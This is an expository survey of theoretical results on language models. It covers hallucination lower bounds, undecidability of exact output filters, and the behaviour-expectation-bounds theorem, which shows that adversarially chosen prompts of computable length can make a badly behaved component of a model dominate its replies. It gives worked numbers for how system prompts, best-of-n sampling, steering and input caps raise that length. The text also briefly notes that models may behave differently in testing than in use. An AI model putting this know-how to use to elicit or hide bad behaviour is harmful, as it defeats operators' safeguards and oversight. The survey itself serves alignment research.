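Model 3 gets input 1 right by chance, but it is wrong on every input from 3 onwards because the construction takes its answers into account. Model 4 is wrong on every input from 4 onwards. In the same way, every model in the list is wrong on all but finitely many inputs. Better architecture, more data and cleverer prompts don't help, because the improved model is also a computable function and the construction can be repeated for it.

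The theorem shows that no single training method can master every conceivable truth. For every model there is some truth that it gets wrong, but it doesn't follow that there is one truth that every model gets wrong. For example, if the truth is the sum of two whole numbers, a short program is right on every input. The truth in the proof is constructed only to contradict the models in the list, and people may never ask a question about it.

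Xu and colleagues also give examples that don't depend on such a construction. A list of all strings of length $n$ made from two letters has $2^n$ entries. All existing models compute each answer in polynomial time, so none can produce the full list once $n$ is large enough. This is a real limit, but few users will reach it, since the correct answer for $n = 50$ would be about 56 quadrillion characters long.

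They also limit the result to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data, since a model that never answers never hallucinates. They note that the proof assumes a model learns about the truth only from examples, so it doesn't cover systems that consult a database or another outside source. They acknowledge that their framework gives little insight into probabilities, so their conclusion that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world doesn't show how often it happens.

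### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal result and strengthen it by constructing one truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. That truth can't itself be computable, since a program that computed it would be a computable model that never errs. They also prove that the probability of an error can still be made as small as one likes.

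The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Give each whole number $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ a probability proportional to $2^{-i}$. These weights add up to 2, so the probabilities are $2^{-i}/2$, and the numbers from $m$ upwards have a total probability of

$$\sum_{i=m}^{\infty} \frac{2^{-i}}{2} = 2^{-m}.$$

For $m = 20$ this probability is about one in a million, although infinitely many numbers lie above 20. A model that errs on every input from number 20 onwards would therefore err on about one input in a million. But the even numbers are also infinite, and their probability is two thirds. So we can't infer from a set of errors being infinite whether its probability is high or low.

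The proof that errors can be made rare uses a training method that nobody would use in practice. It stores every question and answer in the training data, repeats the stored answer when a question recurs, and otherwise returns an empty reply. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every question with an appreciable probability. Suzuki and colleagues assume that the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions in use, and that every training answer is acceptable. They note that the second assumption is strong, but that the argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable.

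To say in advance how much data is enough, they also need to know something about the length of the inputs. Suppose that at most a share $\varepsilon/2$ of inputs are longer than $n$ characters, and let $k$ be the number of possible inputs up to that length. Then the error probability is below $\varepsilon$, with a confidence of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, if the number of training examples exceeds

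$$\frac{2k}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{k}{\varepsilon}.$$

With an alphabet of 27 characters, an error probability of 2 percent and inputs that exceed 20 characters at most 1 percent of the time, this comes to about $3 \times 10^{32}$ examples. Without further assumptions, no training method can avoid needing numbers on this scale. If there is too little data compared with the number of possible inputs, every training method has an average error of at least one half for some set of correct answers and some distribution of inputs.

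If the input lengths are unknown, some amount of data is still sufficient for each distribution, but nobody can say beforehand how much. Suzuki and colleagues use their result to argue that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. This conclusion is fair because the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate above zero. They don't offer the result as evidence that present models rarely err, and it requires so much data that it doesn't set a useful maximum error rate.

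The difference between counting errors and measuring their rate also matters in the theory of language generation, which studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must keep producing valid strings. In the usual model, a successful algorithm eventually stops making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that for some collections of languages no algorithm can do this, but one can make infinitely many errors at a rate that approaches zero. For example, an algorithm that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would never stop making errors, but it would make only 1,000 in the first million steps, a rate of 0.1 percent, and the rate would keep falling.

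### No exact filter

A developer who can't rely on a model to avoid forbidden outputs might filter its outputs. Amer and colleagues ask when a filter can be exact, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one. They call a model "full" if every finite string is a possible output for some prompt. A class of strings is decidable if some program always finishes and correctly determines whether any given string belongs to the class. They prove that a full model has an exact filter if and only if the forbidden class is decidable.

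A program that decides the class can serve as the filter, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that an exact filter exists and we want to know whether the string $w$ is forbidden. We run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until it outputs $w$. The search must end because the model is full. We then give the filter $w$ and the prompt that produced it. Because the filter is exact, it classifies $w$ correctly, so this procedure decides the class.

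If the class is undecidable, the filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections to it would produce a procedure that decides the class. So a filter that lets no forbidden output through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

Whether a text contains a banned phrase is decidable, so an exact filter for such texts exists. Classes that depend on what a text means or does can be undecidable. One example is the class of programs that delete a user's files when run. Given any program $M$, one can write another that first runs $M$ without touching the files and, if $M$ ever finishes, deletes them. An exact filter would have to determine whether $M$ finishes, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every $M$. Checking each action as the program runs avoids this problem. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that can inspect every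 action and stop it before it happens only needs to detect the deletion command.

The paper states limits on what follows from the theorem, and these matter more for measured propensities than the theorem itself. A model with a length cap isn't full. It has finitely many outputs, so the forbidden ones form a finite list, and a program containing that list would be an exact filter, though possibly nobody knows how to build it. No algorithm can produce the right filter for every length cap, because such an algorithm would decide the original class.

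The theorem also puts no positive lower bound on the average error. For any $\delta > 0$, some finite set $U$ of texts has a probability above $1 - \delta$ under the model. A filter that passes the permitted members of $U$ and blocks everything else lets no forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one with a probability below $\delta$. If $\delta$ is one in a million, the filter errs on fewer than one output in a million on average, though it still errs on infinitely many strings. Building the filter requires classifying the members of $U$ correctly as permitted or forbidden, and no single algorithm can do that for every finite set.

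The theorem also applies to filters that make random choices. For an undecidable class, any such filter gives the wrong verdict at least half the time on some output. That probability is over the filter's random choices on one particular output, which the model might produce once in $10^{60}$ draws, so it doesn't determine the filter's error rate in use. A low average error rate also offers little protection if an adversary chooses the prompts.

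Amer and colleagues advise policymakers not to require that a system never produce a class of output defined by meaning or effect. They recommend that the requirement specify a tolerated error rate for a given distribution of uses and a given adversary, and who reviews the cases that go wrong. This is good advice because an evaluator can test such a requirement by sampling. But an automatic judge is also a filter, so it can't label every output correctly when the class is undecidable. The requirement therefore also has to name the judge and allow for its errors.

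### Bounding the hallucination rate from below

Kalai and Vempala derive a minimum rate from assumptions about what a model can learn. They consider arbitrary facts, such as that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. No rule determines whether such a statement is true, so a model that hasn't seen it in training can't work it out. They also assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in ordinary text.

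Suppose a fifth of the facts in new text never appeared in the training data. A calibrated model must assign about a fifth of its probability to statements that weren't in that data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false statements.

We can estimate the share of unseen facts by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If we remove one training fact at random, the chance that it appears nowhere else in the data equals the share of facts that appear once. The removed fact stands in for the next new one. This is the Good–Turing method, which statisticians also use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

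Let $m_1$ be that share among $n$ training documents, and suppose there are at least $e^s$ false statements for every true one. Then, with a probability of at least $1 - \eta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m_1 - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6 \ln(6/\eta)}{n}}.$$

If there are a million documents, a fifth of the facts appear once, each fact has a million falsehoods, and $\eta = 0.01$, then a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19 percent of the time when it states facts of this kind.

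The formula assumes that the training documents are independent draws from a world that doesn't change, that each contains at most one such fact, that all the facts are true, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and equally probable on average. Kalai and Vempala argue that prompts from a different distribution could make the model hallucinate more, so some of these simplifications make the bound more cautious. The assumption about unseen statements has the opposite effect, because a model that can predict some facts from others will hallucinate less often than the bound implies.

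The bound doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, where rules settle the answer, or invented references to articles, since most real articles appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala also say that the bound doesn't mean hallucination is inevitable, since further training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated.

### Errors as a class probability

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to errors in general. They divide a finite set of plausible outputs into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. If $\hat p$ is the model's distribution after pretraining, its error rate is $\hat p(E)$, the class probability of $E$. They then link this rate to the simpler task of judging whether a given output is valid.

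In this task, half of the outputs come from the training distribution $p$, which contains no errors, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model serves as the judge. An output counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Let $A$ be the set of outputs that pass this test, and let $e$ be the share of outputs that the model misjudges. Then

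$$\hat p(E) \;\ge\; 2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|.$$

The proof takes a few lines. The misjudged outputs are valid ones outside $A$ and errors inside $A$, so

$$2e = p(V \setminus A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}.$$

Each error inside $A$ has probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the second term is at most $\hat p(E \cap A)$. The first term is the probability that a training output lies outside $A$, which is at most $\delta$ more than the model's probability of producing an output outside $A$. The model's probability of that is the sum of $\hat p(E \setminus A)$ and the probability of the valid outputs outside $A$, which is at most $|V|/|E|$ because each has probability at most $1/|E|$. Adding the two bounds gives $2e \le \hat p(E) + |V|/|E| + \delta$.

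Suppose a model is asked for a person's birthday and picks one of the 365 dates at random, while the training distribution always gives the right date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test classifies every date as invalid. This is wrong only for the right date, which makes up half of the task, so $e$ is one half. No output passes the test, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5 percent, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

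A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Its only output passes the test, but the training distribution never produces it, so $\delta$ is 1. The bound is then negative, so it gives no information. Whether the theorem implies a high error rate therefore depends on $\delta$, which measures one kind of miscalibration.

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ isn't zero, then scaling the probabilities of the outputs in $A$ up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training has an incentive to remove the gap. In the case of arbitrary facts, they replace $e$ with a quantity that can be counted. Let $r$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". With 99 percent probability, the error rate is at least

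$$r - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays with $N$ at 100 million, $r$ at 20 percent and $\delta$ at 0, the bound is 18 percent. They also describe a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20 percent in this case, so the bound can't be much higher.

These results assume that the training data contain no errors and that the questions in training and in use come from the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect real data to lead to more errors. But in their section on calibration, they write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

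"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains the errors of finished chatbots by incentives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. The paper proposes that benchmark instructions state the required confidence and a matching penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent sure. This argument is about how developers train and test models, and it gives no minimum error rate.

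Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, remove the need for calibration. They use the setting of Kalai and Vempala, in which a model writes without a prompt, and define the innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. The training statements are all true, so every hallucination is a new statement. To estimate how many new statements are hallucinations, they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. If at most one unseen statement in a million is a fact, a model that produces new statements 30 percent of the time will, on average, hallucinate at least 29.99997 percent of the time.

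Das and Srivastava's bounds also don't weaken as the training data grow. Under the same assumptions, an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala gives no information once there are about as many training statements as there are falsehoods per fact, so it doesn't rule out eliminating hallucinations with enough data. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps producing new statements.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. In this setting, a fact is a statement that the source of the training data can produce, and the model cannot reason its way to a new one. A chatbot that correctly adds two numbers nobody has added before produces a new, true statement, so the innovation rate of a model that can calculate does not show how often it is wrong.

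## When the prompt is chosen by an adversary: behaviour expectation bounds

A low average rate on ordinary prompts doesn't show how a model behaves on the worst prompt, which is the one someone trying to misuse it will look for. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will make a badly behaved component of the model dominate its replies, however small that component's initial weight. Unlike most arguments from infinite output spaces, the paper's framework, called behaviour expectation bounds, gives a useful number, a prompt length sufficient for this to happen.

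### Scores and classes

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence $s$ a score $B(s)$ between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The model's propensity after the prompt $x$ is the expected score of its next sentence:

$$B_P(x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, B(s).$$

A class probability is a special case of an expected score. If members of a bad class $A$ score 0 and all other sentences score 1, the expected score is $1 - P(A \mid x)$. If the scores are −1 and +1 instead, it is $1 - 2P(A \mid x)$, so an expected score of 0.98 means that 1 percent of sampled sentences are bad.

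With graded scores, the expected score combines how often a model behaves badly with how badly it behaves. A model that scores 0.8 on every sentence has the same expected score as one that scores +1 nine times in ten and −1 the tenth time, but only the second ever writes something very bad. The expected score does limit the probability of the class $A$ of sentences that score −0.5 or less. Each of these sentences scores at least 1.5 below the maximum of 1, so if the expected score is 0.8, the probability of $A$ is at most 0.2/1.5, or about 13 percent. To guarantee a probability below one in a million, the expected score would have to exceed 0.9999985, so the class probability is more convenient for rare harms.

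### One author or the other

The theorem treats the model as a mixture. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that the model, starting from nothing, gives to a whole text $s$, including any prompt. Then

$$P(s) = \alpha\, P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P_+(s),$$

where $P_-$ is the badly behaved part, $P_+$ the well-behaved part and $\alpha$ the weight of the bad part. It is as if a lottery picked one of two authors before the first word, and that author then wrote everything.

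Anyone can split any distribution in this way, for instance by the sources of the training text, so the formula alone assumes nothing. Two conditions give it content. The bad part must stay bad, with an expected score of at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt. Its text must also keep looking different from the good part's text. If $s$ is a text of any length drawn from the bad part, then

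$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_-}\big[\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_-(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, P_+(\cdot \mid s)\big) \,\big] > \beta.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence here is the average evidence that the next piece of text gives for the bad author, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Wolf and colleagues use sentences as the unit of text, but the argument works equally well with tokens.

### From Bayes' rule to a prompt length

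Let $w$ be the weight of the bad part after the prompt $x$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{P_-(x)}{P_+(x)}.$$

The last term is a sum with one entry per token. In texts drawn from the bad part, each token adds more than $\beta$ on average, so $n$ tokens add more than $n\beta$ on average. At least one text must reach that average, so some prompt of $n$ tokens raises the log odds by more than $n\beta$.

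The expected score of the reply is the average of the two parts' scores, weighted by $w$ and $1-w$. The scores differ by at most 2, so the reply's expected score is at most $\gamma + 2(1-w)$. To bring it below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, a prompt of this length is enough:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right).$$

Suppose the bad part has a weight of one in a million and each prompt token raises its log odds by 0.5 nats. The log odds start at −13.8, so the two parts have about even odds after 28 tokens (13.8/0.5 = 27.6).

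| Prompt tokens | Evidence for the bad part (nats) | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 14 | 55% |
| 40 | 20 | 99.8% |

The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the bad part's weight, so making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds 14 tokens. Reaching even odds takes 56 tokens at a weight of 1 in $10^{12}$ and 277 at 1 in $10^{60}$, although a service with a billion outputs a day would never produce an event as rare as the latter by chance.

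A low probability of bad output on ordinary prompts therefore does not bound the probability on prompts an adversary chooses. If ordinary prompts are texts that the mixture would write, $w$ averages exactly $\alpha$ over them, so in the example it exceeds one half on at most two prompts in a million. A large random test would find almost no bad outputs, even though some 40-token prompt gives the bad part almost all the weight.

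Two common safeguards force the adversary to use a longer prompt but don't rule out a successful one. Before the user's prompt, an operator can place fixed text that counts as evidence for the good part. If the text contains 100 tokens that each favour the good part by 0.5 nats, the user needs 100 more tokens to cancel it. Wolf and colleagues prove, under stronger conditions, that the required length grows in proportion to the length of the fixed text. An operator can also draw $n$ replies and keep the best one, which adds $\ln n / \beta$ tokens to the required length, or about nine tokens for 100 replies.

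### A positive probability is not a positive weight

The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour that the model has some probability of showing, which is broader than the theorem. Consider a model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the rest. Bad sentences have a positive probability, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply because no part of this model with a positive weight stays bad. Such a part would soon produce texts made mostly of bad sentences, which this model almost never writes.

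Sampling from a model's full probabilities gives every harmful text some chance, but this does not establish that $\alpha$ is above zero, which requires a component of the model's distribution that behaves badly throughout a text. Models whose behaviour can change partway through a text may also fail the condition, because a bad beginning is then weaker evidence of what follows.

Since $P(s)$ is at least $\alpha P_-(s)$, a text's total surprisal under the model can exceed its surprisal under the bad part by at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 13.8 nats in the example, however long the text is. The average excess per token must therefore shrink toward zero as the text grows, which researchers can test. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a pattern like this for three roles. Text written in a role at first has higher surprisal under a model with a plain prompt than under the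 same model instructed to play that role, and the gap in average surprisal narrows as the text goes on. The paper offers the Bayesian interpretation as speculation, and any model that picks up a writer's style from context would probably show a similar decline.

Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show the bad side of agreeableness and used the original as the good part. The copy's text gave about 20 nats of evidence per sentence. In another experiment, the original model's replies turned bad after a few sentences of such text, close to the three that the theory predicted from the fitted values. Across the traits they studied, the fitted weights ranged from about 1 in 66 million to 1 in 10 trillion.

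These tests support the mechanism, but the numbers describe the trained copies that stood in for parts of the model more than any real part. The two experiments used copies trained on differently formatted text. With one format the original model kept its behaviour, and with the other it did not. A real part with a weight of 1 in 10 trillion could not keep gaining 20 nats per sentence on the whole model, because its total lead would pass the limit of 30 nats within two sentences.

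Wolf and colleagues also found that $\beta$ was about five times smaller for a model without alignment training. They conjecture that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If training cut the weight from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 while raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 nats per token, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from 70 tokens to 28.

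### Evidence from later models

The closest empirical check comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make certain statements, after showing it up to 128 sample answers that fitted a persona, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. In their formula, the log odds of answering in the persona are

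$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = b + c\,N^{1-\eta} + a\,m,$$

where $N$ is the number of sample answers, $m$ the strength of the steering, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\eta$ are fitted numbers. Predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, and the formula also predicted well how many answers it took for the persona to take over.

This is Bayes' rule with evidence that accumulates more slowly than the number of examples. Wolf and colleagues had shown that their argument still holds if the evidence from the $n$-th piece of text shrinks no faster than $\beta/n^{\eta}$ with $\eta < 1$, because the total grows without limit. With $\eta = 0.5$ and 0.5 nats from the first token, the example needs about 210 tokens instead of 28, and the required length grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the inverse weight. If the evidence shrank as $0.5/n^2$, the total would never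 exceed 0.82 nats, and a typical bad text would only about double the odds, however long it was.

The fit is impressive, but it covers only small models and two-way choices, and it describes average behaviour rather than behaviour on individual prompts. The held-out data came from steering strengths left out of the fit, which is an easier test than predicting a new persona. Many other accounts of learning from examples would also predict an S-shaped curve.

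The theorem concerns models that nobody alters while they run, so it doesn't cover steering, and Wolf and colleagues point to run-time control of a model's activations as a possible remedy. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, which moves the crossover but doesn't remove it. In the example, steering that lowers the log odds of the bad part by 5 nats would add only ten tokens to the prompt length needed to reach the crossover.

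Other researchers have asked whether models follow Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used data whose order doesn't matter. For such data, a Bayesian's forecast for the next observation must equal the average of its forecasts for a later one, taken over imagined values of the observations in between. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this in some settings. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable models update their stated credences more consistently. But according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answer without reasoning first still fail to do Bayesian inference accurately from a prompt.

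These failures damage the theorem less than they seem to. The weight $w$ follows from the probabilities that the model gives to whole texts, so it obeys Bayes' rule automatically, without the model having to compute it as a belief. The parts of a mixture can also be sensitive to order, in which case the test by Falck and colleagues doesn't apply to them. The conditions on the parts can still fail. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) raises a similar point about an earlier theorem on learning from examples, which needs the sources to be distinguishable and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts.

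In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an account similar to the mixture. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This makes a persistent bad author more plausible, but it doesn't give a value for $\alpha$ or show that the other characters would stay bad after every prompt.

### Short prompts and vanishing weights

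The theorem applies only if the adversary's prompt fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A long window offers little protection if each token keeps adding evidence. At 0.5 nats per token, 100,000 tokens would overcome a weight of 1 in $10^{21{,}700}$ on the bad part. A tight limit on the user's input helps more. In the example, a cap of 20 tokens holds the bad part to 2.2 percent, provided that no prompt can average more than 0.5 nats per token. The theorem gives no such maximum, because $\beta$ is a lower limit on the average evidence and some tokens may carry far more. If a system accepts only a fixed set of inputs, that set may not include the prompt that the theorem shows to exist, and an evaluator can instead estimate the class probability for each permitted input.

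Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that much alignment training only reweights outputs, so whatever was possible before remains possible. That is right for single outputs, but it doesn't show that training can't bring the weight to zero, because the model that ignores its prompt can produce every bad sentence and still has no persistent bad part. In their experiments, the rate of harmful output levelled off above zero as filtering effort increased. A keyword rule labelled the outputs, though, so false positives could account for some or all of that floor.

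Developers usually limit how far training may move a model from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the largest gain in expected reward for a given KL limit. For a yes-or-no class on one prompt, the limit hardly matters, because deleting a class of probability $p$ requires a KL divergence of $-\ln(1-p)$ nats, which is about a millionth of a nat for a class with probability one in a million.

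If training instead subtracts $\lambda$ times the divergence from the reward, the best attainable model multiplies each text's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales. If every text in the bad part has a reward one point lower than the texts in the good part, the bad part still keeps a positive weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its odds fall by a factor of about 22,000, which adds 20 tokens to the required prompt.

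Even if training removed the bad part, a finite test could not confirm it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model's behaviour depends on cues that differ between testing and use, good behaviour on a finite set of tests may fit several hypotheses about its behaviour elsewhere. The mixture has the same problem even without such cues. If the bad part has a weight of one in a million on every ordinary prompt, a million single replies may well all come from the good part. They would certainly do so if the weight were zero, but then the theorem would no longer imply that a 40-token prompt can bring out the bad part.
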